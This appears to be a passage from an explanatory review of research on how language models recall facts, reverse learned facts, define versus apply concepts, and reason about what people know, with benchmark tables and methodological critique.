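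This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented facts. A song that reached the rank a week later cannot be an outdated answer, yet Gemini 3 Flash had about as much trouble with later songs as with earlier ones. It may just confuse neighbouring dates. GPT-5.4 had more trouble with earlier songs, which fits the idea of leftover answers better.

### Smaller models and the effect of guessing

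Davidson and colleagues also report that distillation widens the gap. They compared three models from each company, and the largest of each three was not distilled. The table gives averages over prices, scores and lottery numbers at low reasoning effort, with accuracy in per cent and gaps in percentage points. The last column doubles the checking error to allow for guessing, and a negative number means recall did better.

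| Model | Recall | Checking | Gap | Gap scaled for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45 | 73 | 28 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 30 | 63 | 33 | −4 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0 | 39 | 39 | −22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 83 | 18 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 82 | 20 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 67 | 31 | −2 |

Distilled models lose more recall than checking accuracy, so the gap between the two scores widens before we allow for guessing. Once we do, the widening disappears. A model that knew 45% of the facts and tossed a coin for the rest would score 72.5% on checking, and GPT-5.4 scored 73%.

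A factual gap still appears in some tests. On the 2013 basketball games, GPT-5.4 was still better at checking than at recalling after scaling, and the small open models could check invented facts that they almost never recalled. The averages combine such facts with others that a model knows well or not at all. Even so, they show that a wider raw gap in a smaller model is poor evidence that the model recognises more than it can recall.

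The comparison also can't separate the effect of distillation from that of size, because the distilled models are presumably smaller. The larger model can also recall most of what they can. In the Gemini family, they also fall further behind at rejecting false claims than at accepting true ones. Flash Lite accepted 78% of true claims, compared with Pro's 82%, but rejected only 56% of false ones, compared with Pro's 83%.

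GPT-5.4 Nano's recall score is low partly because it refuses most questions about poorly covered facts, which is sensible because it would almost certainly get them wrong. But it never refuses to check a claim, even though its checks are less accurate than a coin toss.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) give a clearer view of size in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, which tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first gave a model the passage leading up to a fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. If it usually succeeded at either, they counted the fact as stored. They counted the fact as recalled only if the model could correctly answer four questions without the passage, two of them in reverse order. The second standard is much stricter, which accounts for part of the difference between the two scores.

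Between the 1-billion and 27-billion versions of Gemma 3, the share of facts stored rose from 14% to 76%, and the share recalled without thinking rose from 1% to 36%. The gap therefore grew from 13 to 40 points. Calderon and colleagues conclude that scale adds to what a model stores but does not necessarily improve its access to it. However, the share of stored facts that the model could not recall fell from 94% to 53%, which suggests that access did improve. The gap grew only because the larger model stored so many more facts.

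The strongest models had stored nearly all the facts in this test. GPT-5 had stored 95% and Gemini 3 Pro 98%, but without thinking they recalled only 62% and 72%. Rare facts account for much of the loss. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages but could recall only 63% of those, compared with 85% of the stored facts from the most-visited pages.

### Why more reasoning effort did not help

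Davidson and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of all six commercial models from low to medium. These are the changes, in per cent:

| Model | Recalls the fact | Accepts true claims | Rejects false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45 → 45 | 82 → 90 | 64 → 61 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 30 → 31 | 71 → 91 | 54 → 43 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0 → 0 | 49 → 69 | 29 → 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 → 64 | 82 → 86 | 83 → 84 |
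| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 → 62 | 89 → 90 | 75 → 77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 35 → 35 | 78 → 63 | 56 → 63 |

Recall did not change, but the models' tendency to accept claims did. All three OpenAI models accepted more claims, both true and false. The researchers report the opposite for Gemini, but this result depends on Flash Lite, which accepted fewer claims of both kinds. The two larger Gemini models barely changed.

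Two chains of thought from Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest how this can happen. The model was checking lottery numbers from decades ago, which it evidently could not recall. In one case it accepted the numbers, reasoning that statements in such prompts often come from an accurate dataset. In the other it rejected them, reasoning that such specific numbers were probably made up as a test. When a model can't recall the answer, longer reasoning can turn into speculation about the question, and the model's training may bias that speculation towards yes or no.

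Several studies found that thinking considerably improves recall of simple facts, even though there is nothing to work out. With thinking switched on, the share of facts recalled in Calderon and colleagues' test rose from 62% to 84% for GPT-5 and from 72% to 88% for Gemini 3 Pro. These figures slightly overstate the gain, because they ignore facts that a model recalled without thinking but not with it. Thinking let the reasoning models recall 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and far fewer of those they had not stored. This suggests that thinking mostly helps a model retrieve facts it has already stored.

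Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why reasoning helps models recall facts. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Even this meaningless text raised its accuracy on one set of factual questions from 20.6% to 26.2%, apparently because the model can do useful computation while it processes the extra words. Real chains of thought worked better. They often list related facts, and when the researchers gave the model only those facts, with thinking off, most of the benefit remained. But chains of thought that contained invented facts were more likely to end in a wrong answer.

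These findings are compatible with the flat result for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, since models still do some thinking at low effort. Most of the benefit of thinking may come early. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the meaningless text stopped helping at about 2,000 tokens and then began to do harm. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models did 6.9% worse on recall when forced to skip their reasoning, but only 0.8% better when told to think step by step. Thinking may also help little with old game scores and lottery numbers, because few related facts lead to them.

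Reinforcement learning can improve recall more directly. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that it helped models recall single facts even when they had to answer without written reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025), the same kind of training helped two Qwen3 models recall other facts that were common in text but that they had been unable to produce. So the training may narrow the gap even where a higher effort setting does not.

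### The reversal curse

An earlier discovery showed that a model can learn a fact in one form and be unable to use it in another. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They wrote each fact in 30 different ways but always kept the name and the description in the same order. Then they asked about it in both orders. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, gave these results, in per cent:

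| Order of the fact | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse | Asked in reverse, with the fact in the prompt instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 | 100 |

The model had not even partly learned the reverse. Given the description, it assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random name. Increasing the model's size from 350 million to 175 billion parameters made no difference.

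The last column separates facts held in a model's parameters from facts given in the prompt. Even the smallest GPT-3 could reverse nearly every statement in its prompt, so the models' failure to reverse facts held in their parameters probably comes from how training stores them. When a model learns to predict B after A, training adjusts what the model associates with A but need not adjust what it associates with B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model, in which the parameters that would hold the reverse fact are still zero after training in one direction only.

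Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, repeated the test with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. After training on the invented celebrities, the model scored near zero in reverse, although guessing among the four names offered would have scored 25%. It scored below chance because it always chose names that it had learned to produce as answers, whatever the description said. When the whole training set was put in its prompt instead, it was almost always right. The reversal curse was weaker when the facts belonged to a connected body of knowledge, in which other statements could support the reversed one.

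Berglund and colleagues also tested models on real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. For the pairs it got right, they asked for the parent's child, and it named the celebrity in only 33% of cases, even with ten attempts at each. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when asked. GPT-4's training to protect private individuals may have lowered the second score. But Llama base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child, so instruction tuning can't be the origin of the problem.

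### Reversed questions in later models

Later models do much better on real facts. In Calderon and colleagues' test, GPT-5 without thinking recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the original order and 74% in reverse. With thinking, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. Thinking narrowed the gap for most of the reasoning models, but not for the Gemma 3 models, which could only follow an instruction to reason step by step. Reasoning training may explain this, although the two groups of models differ in many other ways.

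The reversal curse may persist despite the improvement since GPT-4. Text about a well-known fact often states it in both orders, so a model trained on more text may have learned each direction separately. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that more text alone will not be enough, because many facts are so rare that they may appear in only one order. Only a test with invented facts can show whether a model reverses what it has learned, and none of these studies gave GPT-5 such a test.

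Calderon and colleagues argue that newer models know facts in both directions and merely fail to recall them when a question is reversed. When they offered four possible answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. But a list of options also lets a model work in the direction it learned. Asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, a model can recall where each listed band first played and pick Oasis, without having stored anything that leads from the club to the band.

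Thinking could help in the same way, since Gekhman and colleagues found that chains of thought often list candidate answers. Once the model has written down a candidate and a fact about it, that fact is in its context, and even GPT-3 could reverse facts given in context.

Developers can also add the missing direction during training. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write rephrasings and reversals of its training sentences, then trained on those too. Gemini 1.5 Flash then did about as well on the reversed celebrity questions as it had with the facts in its prompt.

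## Defining a concept and using it

A concept differs from a fact because it covers cases that nobody has listed. Abraham Lincoln's birth year is one thing to remember, while "haiku" stands for a rule that separates haikus from all other poems. Mancoridis and colleagues found in 2025 that models often state such a rule correctly but fail at tasks that require using it. They called this "potemkin understanding", after the Potemkin villages, which were supposedly facades with no houses behind them.

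Mancoridis and colleagues open with an example from GPT-4o. The model correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem whose first line ends in "out" and asked for the missing last word of the third line. It answered "soft". In response to a separate prompt, it correctly answered that "out" does not rhyme with "soft".

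### Why an exam for people may not work for models

An exam contains only a tiny share of the questions one could ask about a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that it can still test people's understanding because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways, and examiners choose questions that catch those misunderstandings. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, they can pass the same exam without understanding the concept.

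Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that assigns 1 to every item that is valid under that interpretation and 0 to every other item. The correct interpretation is g. A keystone set S is a minimal set of items such that any interpretation a person might hold that agrees with g on every item in S must equal g. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation f agrees with g on every item in S but differs from g on some other item. Each item on which f and g differ is a potemkin.

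Take the haiku, which has three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, and suppose that people only ever hold the first three of these interpretations:

| Interpretation of "haiku" | Accepts a 5-7-5 poem | Accepts a 5-8-5 poem | Accepts a 6-6-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | No | No |
| Person who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 | No | Yes | No |
| Person who thinks any three-line poem counts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
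| Model that accepts any three lines with 17 syllables | Yes | No | Yes |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone by itself, because only a person with the correct interpretation rejects it. The model also rejects the poem, because it has 18 syllables, and so passes the exam. But the model also accepts the 6-6-5 poem, and that error is a potemkin.

The framework's main practical weakness is that nobody can prove a question is a keystone, because there is no complete list of human misunderstandings. In this example, a person could easily believe that any 17 syllables in three lines make a haiku, and then the 5-8-5 poem would no longer be a keystone.

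Mancoridis and colleagues use a correct definition as their keystone, assuming that a person who can define a haiku understands haikus. This is doubtful, because students memorise definitions they can't apply. The researchers raise a similar objection, using the example of a student who can state the quadratic formula but has never used it. In response, they simulated stricter exams, in which a model also had to classify up to four examples correctly to pass. They then checked whether it got ten further examples right. The share of concepts for which it did rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four extra questions.

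The researchers call this improvement modest, but getting ten answers in a row right is hard. If every answer had the same independent chance of being right, 0.19 would correspond to about 85% accuracy per question and 0.40 to about 91%. A few worked examples therefore seem to be much better evidence of understanding than a definition.

They did not give people the same tasks, so they have not shown that people who can define these concepts would do better. They offer only examples of mistakes that such people would probably not make. In one, GPT-4o stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, then failed to name a length that would complete a triangle with sides of 7 and 2 (anything between 5 and 9 would do). The claim about exams depends on this comparison with people, but the models' failure rates do not.

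### Thirty-two concepts and three ways to use them

The benchmark covers 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku and the slant rhyme (a near rhyme), 9 concepts from game theory, such as Pareto optimality (no player can do better without another doing worse), and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined every concept, and the researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves. They judged 94.2% correct. Each model then had three kinds of task:

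- **Classifying.** The model decides whether an example is a true instance of the concept. The literary examples came from the researchers and from recent poetry competitions, and the game theory examples from economics PhD students. For the biases, the researchers used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and psychologists labelled them.
- **Generating.** The model writes an example under extra conditions. For a literary technique, it might have to write about friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity".
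- **Editing.** The model changes an example so that it fits the concept or stops fitting it, for instance by filling a gap in a haiku.

The "potemkin rate" is how often a model fails these tasks when it has defined the concept correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the rate for classifying but not for the other two tasks. The third column below shows the rates without the doubling.

| Model | Classifying, chance-scaled | Classifying, % wrong | Generating, % wrong | Editing, % wrong |
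|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 0.57 | 28.5 | 43 | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5 | 38 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27 | 41 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 |
| Qwen2-VL (72 billion parameters) | 0.66 | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 27.5 | 40 | 40 |

Doubling the share of wrong answers is a reasonable way to allow for guessing, though some readers object that it makes the models look worse than they are. It also changes how the tasks rank. Classifying is the hardest task on the published scale but the easiest by the plain share of wrong answers.

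A more serious objection is that whether a Reddit post shows "catastrophizing" is a matter of judgement. Three psychologists labelled each post and the majority decided, so a model that sided with the minority counted as wrong. The models disagreed with these labels in 31% to 41% of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed in 31%, although it made no mistakes when it wrote or edited examples of the same biases for a panel of psychologists. Spotting a bias in a real post may be harder than inventing an example, but the labels could also be unreliable.

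Game theory has clear right answers, but some of its generating tasks look impossible. In a symmetric game, every payoff for one player must also appear for the other, but the appendix requires that no number appear twice, even across players. For another concept, the model has to build a table of payoffs that shrinks to a given size as players rule out bad strategies. The appendix describes both the starting and final sizes as random, so unless the researchers screened the draws, some prompts required a final table larger than the starting one. These two concepts make the published rate for this field too high, but they can't explain all the failures, since Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed the generating task for every game theory concept they had defined correctly.

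Even allowing generously for bad items, models of this generation often failed to use concepts they could define. The standard errors understate the uncertainty in the exact rates. The benchmark also includes no base models and no two sizes from the same family, so it can't show whether scale or instruction tuning narrows the gap.

### Does reasoning training help?

The benchmark does include DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the best-known near-matched pair for reasoning training. These are their failure rates, with classifying scaled for chance and standard errors in brackets:

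| Field | Classifying, V3 | Classifying, R1 | Generating, V3 | Generating, R1 | Editing, V3 | Editing, R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 0.56 (0.09) | 0.40 (0.08) | 0.25 (0.13) | 0.42 (0.14) | 0.25 (0.13) | 0.58 (0.14) |
| Game theory | 0.47 (0.09) | 0.18 (0.07) | 0.78 (0.14) | 0.63 (0.17) | 0.40 (0.05) | 0.50 (0.06) |
| Psychological biases | 0.70 (0.11) | 0.82 (0.12) | 0.18 (0.12) | 0.18 (0.12) | 0.18 (0.12) | 0.55 (0.15) |
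| All | 0.57 (0.05) | 0.47 (0.05) | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.39 (0.09) | 0.36 (0.05) | 0.52 (0.05) |

R1 did somewhat better at classifying, by 0.10. Combining the errors of the two rates gives this improvement a standard error of about 0.07, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight worsening to an improvement of 0.24. The two models did equally well at generating, but with at most 32 tasks each, the test could easily have missed a true difference of 0.2 in either direction.

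R1 did worse than V3 on editing by 0.16, a little over twice the published standard error. The real uncertainty is larger, because the published standard errors are about what one gets by treating every edit as an independent trial, and up to 90 of each model's 113 edits came from nine game theory concepts, with ten attempts at each. A model that misunderstands one concept will probably fail most of those ten. The difference would be fairly good evidence if the edits were independent. R1 also did worse in the other two fields, where it failed 13 of 23 edits and V3 failed 5, but that sample is small.

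The clearest improvement is in classifying game theory examples, where R1 was wrong 9% of the time and V3 23.5%. A chain of thought should help here, because a model can check for a Nash equilibrium by going through the payoffs one by one. It has no such procedure for deciding whether a Reddit post shows naive cynicism. With nine comparisons in the table, a difference this large could still be luck. Overall, comparing the two models gives no evidence that reasoning training closed the gap in general, but some reason to think that it helps with concepts a model can apply by calculation.

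### A model can agree with itself and still be wrong

A model that misuses a concept may apply the same wrong idea every time or different ideas on different occasions. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five true and five false examples of each concept. They then showed each example to the model that wrote it, in a new prompt, and asked whether it was a true instance. The incoherence score is the share of answers that don't match what the model was originally asked to write, doubled to allow for guessing. The test resembles the generator-validator test of Li and colleagues, applied to concepts.

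They also built an automated test that does not need a prepared set of concepts:

1. The model answers a question from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions.
2. If the answer is right, the model writes five more questions that test the same concept.
3. It answers each of them, and also writes a version of each answer with a subtle mistake.
4. In a new prompt, it grades an answer as correct or incorrect.
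5. A mismatch counts as a potemkin. The researchers double the share of mismatches here too.

| Model | Incoherence | Automated potemkin rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| o1-mini | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.66 |

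OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models, almost always agreed with their own examples. R1 disagreed with about 2% of its examples, compared with 6.5% for DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model. The difference is two and a half standard errors, and R1 disagreed less often in all three fields. Reasoning training therefore probably makes a model more consistent in this sense, but it isn't necessary, since Gemini 2.0 Flash also rarely disagreed with its own examples without it.

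But R1 still misclassified 23.5% of the examples that other people had written. One explanation is that a model can make the same mistake when it writes and when it judges. A model that treats a haiku as having 5, 8 and 5 syllables will write such a poem and later accept it. In the notation above, it is coherent because it applies the same f both times, but wrong because f ≠ g. Another explanation is that a model can choose easy examples. If it always offers the textbook case of the sunk cost fallacy, it will recognise that case later, but this agreement doesn't show how it would classify borderline cases from someone else.

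For the same pair, however, the automated rate rises from 0.38 for V3 to 0.50 for R1, a difference of about four standard errors. Of the nine models, the two with the most incoherence had two of the three lowest automated rates. The tests evidently measure different things, and the second needs closer examination.

Mancoridis and colleagues describe the automated rate as a lower bound on the true rate of potemkins. They reason that when a model rejects an answer it meant to be right, either the answer or the rejection is wrong, and either error reveals a misunderstanding. The automated rate leaves out wrong answers that the model accepts, so the true rate can only be higher. In their published example, which fits the first part of this argument, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked that answer wrong.

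The argument does not hold in general. A mismatch shows that something went wrong, but the cause may have been a slip or a badly written question with no single right answer. The grading prompt also required the model to accept an answer only if everything in it, including the reasoning, was completely correct, so a model might reject a good answer over a minor flaw. Nor does the argument account for the altered answers. If the model's alteration left an answer correct, a grader is right to accept it, but the test still counts a potemkin.

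A model can get a very high rate simply by always giving the same verdict. If it accepted everything, it would be wrong about every altered answer and right about all the others, so half its judgements would be mismatches and its doubled score would be 1. Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 0.86, may be close to this, but the published figures do not separate altered answers that were accepted from unaltered answers that were rejected. The doubled figure is also not a lower bound on how often anything happens. The overall rate of 0.62 means that 31% of the judgements did not match, which is substantial self-contradiction but does not show how many concepts the models had misunderstood.

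### Training the link between a definition and its exercises

If models learn definitions and exercises separately, practice that connects them should help. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CORE*, tried this in mathematics. They translated a Chinese algebra textbook into English by hand, which made it less likely that models had already seen the questions. The textbook provided 236 passages explaining concepts and 140 multiple-choice exercises. When GPT-4o failed an exercise because of a conceptual mistake, it could usually still recite the concept correctly. In one case it stated the rational root theorem, which limits the fractions that can solve a polynomial equation, and then misjudged a question in which the numerator and denominator were swapped.

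The team had a language model write quizzes on each concept and trained small models on the quizzes in three ways. The simplest, CORE-Base, is ordinary reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. The small model learns by comparing several attempts at the same question, so it learns nothing from a question when every attempt fails. When that happens, the other two methods put the textbook's explanation of the concept into the prompt.

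CORE-CR replaces some of the failed attempts with new ones that the model wrote with the explanation in view, and adds a bonus to their reward. CORE-KL trains the model to write without the explanation as it would with it. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (sum over the words of a solution of the distance between the model's predictions with the explanation and without it)

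The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The weight λ is 0.03 if the solution written with the explanation is correct and 0.005 otherwise. In all the tests, the models worked without the explanations.

These are the results for Qwen2-Math-7B, the main model, in per cent correct:

| Training | Textbook exercises | TheoremQA (applying theorems) | OlympiadBench (competition problems) |
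|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 34.6 | 28.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45.0 | 44.2 | 19.7 |
| CORE-Base | 50.7 | 40.4 | 33.9 |
| CORE-CR | 52.1 | 42.3 | 34.5 |
| CORE-KL | 55.7 | 44.2 | 32.9 |

On the textbook exercises, the best method raised the number of correct answers from 65 to 78 out of 140. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the quizzes accounts for six of the thirteen additional correct answers, and the explanations account for at most seven. Seven is a small difference, since each score has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Rewarding answers at random brought little improvement on other benchmarks, so the gains did not come from reinforcement learning alone. The gains also largely remained when the quizzes came from a model of the same family and size, so it is unlikely that the model was just copying a stronger teacher.

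On three other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, CORE-CR raised the average over nine benchmarks by only 0.3 to 0.8 points, and some scores fell. Gao and colleagues did not test whether the models' definitions also changed, so they measured better use of concepts but not the gap between defining and using them. The best version still got 44% of the textbook exercises wrong. No one has published a test of the method on a large model.

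### Concepts in newer models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the potemkin benchmark on models from 2026. A survey from October of that year, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still relies on the 2025 results when it describes how models define a rhyme scheme and then fail to apply it. The closest thing to a repeat is the incoherence test in the later study by Mancoridis and Hitzig. Ten models, including GPT-5.2, averaged 0.89 when they judged their own single examples, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and full agreement scores 1. They disagreed with about 5.5% of their examples, which doubles to an incoherence score of 0.11, compared with an average of 0.22 on the same doubled scale in 2025. The tests were not identical, and R1's results showed that a model can lower this score without getting much better at using the concept.

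In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) tested whether recent models can judge definitions. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping in related words. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5.2 caught most of the false definitions but rejected many correct ones, often citing faults that did not exist. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to notice problems but accept the definition anyway. Written reasoning did not consistently improve the models' judgments.

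The materials may explain part of this. The published prompt has a place for the definition but none for the term, and it is hard to judge a definition without knowing what it defines. One of the "false" definitions is also more vague than wrong. It describes a hyperparameter as a variable that defines "the structure and how it is trained", without the words "of a neural network". The study did not test whether the models could use the terms, so it can't show whether the gap between defining and using them has closed.

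Two other 2026 studies did require models to use a rule. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) tested 16 models that accept images on learning a new visual concept from one positive example and a few negative ones. Given text descriptions of the objects and the rule, all but the smallest InternVL3.5 model applied the rule with at least 98% accuracy. When the models had to infer the rule using the same descriptions, ten of the 16 scored only 46% to 69%. Applying a simple rule written in the prompt is evidently easy for most of these models. GPT-4o's rhyme differed because the model had to recall the rule from its parameters.

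Writing the rule down first does not always solve the problem, though. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), models worked out the laws of an invented world, restated them in a form they could calculate with, and then made predictions. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three of its five trials, GPT-5.5 two and Gemini 3.1 Pro one. Opus failed both times at the restatement, where it dropped or distorted a law it had stated correctly one step earlier. Five trials are too few to rank the models or estimate a failure rate, but they show that a frontier model of mid-2026 could still state a rule correctly and then omit or misstate it when preparing to use it.

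## Knowing what someone believes and predicting what they will do

People act on what they believe, so anyone predicting what a person will do has to set aside facts that person doesn't know. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel "theory of mind". In their best-known test, Sally puts an object away and leaves the room, and Anne moves it. A child who expects Sally to look where she left it can distinguish what Sally believes from what is true.

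This test has probably appeared many times in language models' training data, so passing it proves little. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) therefore created new stories from everyday life for *SimpleToM* and asked separately what a character knows and what follows from it.

### Mary and the mouldy crisps

In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps. Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. The model gets three questions with two options each:

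1. **Awareness.** Is Mary likely to know about the mould? (No.)
2. **Behaviour.** Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (Pay.)
3. **Judgment.** Mary paid and did not report the mould. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "notices", so the model has to infer that nobody can see into a closed can. They cover ten kinds of situation, including hidden faults in second-hand goods and secrets on locked devices.

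Four language models wrote 3,600 stories, and three people checked each one. They judged whether the hidden fact was unusual, whether the character would probably miss it, and whether one of the two actions made sense only if the character knew the fact and the other only if the character didn't. The 1,147 stories that passed every check by all three of their checkers were kept. The checkers had passed a qualifying test that 81 of 100 applicants failed.

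Gu and colleagues also asked people the questions for 50 of the stories. People's accuracy was high on all three questions and dropped much less than the models' between the first question and the other two. This is only a rough check, with one answer to each of the 150 questions, but it suggests that the questions make sense to people.

### Why the gap first grew

The table shows 14 of the 21 models, with accuracy in per cent. The gap is awareness minus the average of the other two scores, so for GPT-4o it is 95.6 − (49.5 + 15.3)/2, or about 63 points.

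| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment | Average of behaviour and judgment | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 | 18.4 | 18 |
| Ministral 8B | 62.5 | 26.9 | 50.0 | 38.5 | 24 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.2 | 23.6 | 16.7 | 20.2 | 67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.1 | 38.5 | 54.6 | 46.6 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 | 34.1 | 64 |
| GPT-4 | 96.6 | 63.0 | 19.5 | 41.3 | 55 |
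| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 | 32.4 | 63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 | 46.0 | 52 |
| GPT-4.5 | 97.0 | 67.8 | 26.7 | 47.3 | 50 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 | 71.8 | 24 |
| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 | 45.7 | 53 |
| o3-mini | 85.4 | 66.8 | 41.3 | 54.1 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 | 69.8 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 | 52.2 | 46 |

All 21 models score higher on awareness than on the harder questions. GPT-3.5 has the smallest gap because it fails all three questions. Ministral 8B has the same gap as o1-preview, although its average on the harder questions is only slightly more than half of o1-preview's.

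Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o the gap more than tripled, because models mastered the easy question, awareness, first. Awareness rose by 59 points and behaviour by 42, while judgment fell by 14. Awareness was then so close to its ceiling that almost any further change in the gap had to come from behaviour and judgment.

The conditional failure rate for behaviour moved the other way. Among the stories where GPT-3.5 got awareness right, it must have failed the behaviour question at least 79% of the time. Based on the published scores, this rate was between 48% and 53% for GPT-4o and about 35% for GPT-5. A correct answer about awareness therefore became a better predictor of a correct answer about behaviour, even as the gap between the two widened.

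Size alone did not help with judgment. Llama 3.1 405B was 20 points better than the 8B version at predicting behaviour but 45 points worse at judging it. The smaller model scored close to chance and was often inconsistent. In a third of the stories, it predicted the wrong action and then gave the right judgment.

GPT-4o scored 15.3% on judgment. Guessing can't explain a score that far below 50%, because on 1,147 questions with two options it would almost always give between 47% and 53%. The most likely cause is that the model has information about the mould that Mary lacks, and judges her as if she had it too.

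GPT-4o's score of 49.5% on behaviour doesn't necessarily mean it was guessing. Models predicted behaviour almost as well as awareness in stories about people selling doubtful health products, but much worse in several other kinds of story. The score may therefore average over situations GPT-4o handles well and others it gets systematically wrong.

The wording of the judgment question may exaggerate the problem. Saying that Mary paid "and not" that she reported the mould could imply that she knew about it and ignored it. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings on three models and never got a score above 30%, but their published alternatives all still mention both actions. People mostly answered the same kind of question correctly, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

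A second weakness is that every character in the benchmark is unaware. The right answer is therefore always "no" when the question is about awareness, the action of someone who suspects nothing when it is about behavior, and "reasonable" when it is about judging that behavior. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters scored 91.8% on awareness, while the 3-billion-parameter version scored 62.1%. The smaller model probably doesn't understand people better, and may just answer "no" more often.

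### Reasoning models do not follow a simple rule

Reasoning models do not consistently have smaller gaps than other models. Among models that are good at awareness, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models, have the two smallest gaps. But the full release of o1, three months after o1-preview, has a gap of 53 points, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no built-in reasoning. GPT-5, released almost a year after o1-preview, scores about 20 points lower than o1-preview on both behaviour and judgment.

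These models differ in too many undisclosed ways for anyone outside OpenAI to say why. Training on mathematics and code may reward a model for using every fact in the prompt, whereas here it has to ignore one, or safety training may make models quick to recommend reporting a hazard. Neither explanation has been tested, and the benchmark leaves out DeepSeek-V3, so R1 has no matched model to compare it with.

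Raising o1's reasoning effort to high made almost no difference. Its score went from 58.8% to 60.2% on behaviour and from 32.5% to 33.3% on judgment, both changes within the margin of error. Longer reasoning helps only if it covers what the character knows, and it may not. In one story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbour sees her with it. GPT-4o, told to reason step by step, wrote that the neighbour would worry about safety and call animal control, but its reasoning didn't address how the neighbour could know about the snake.

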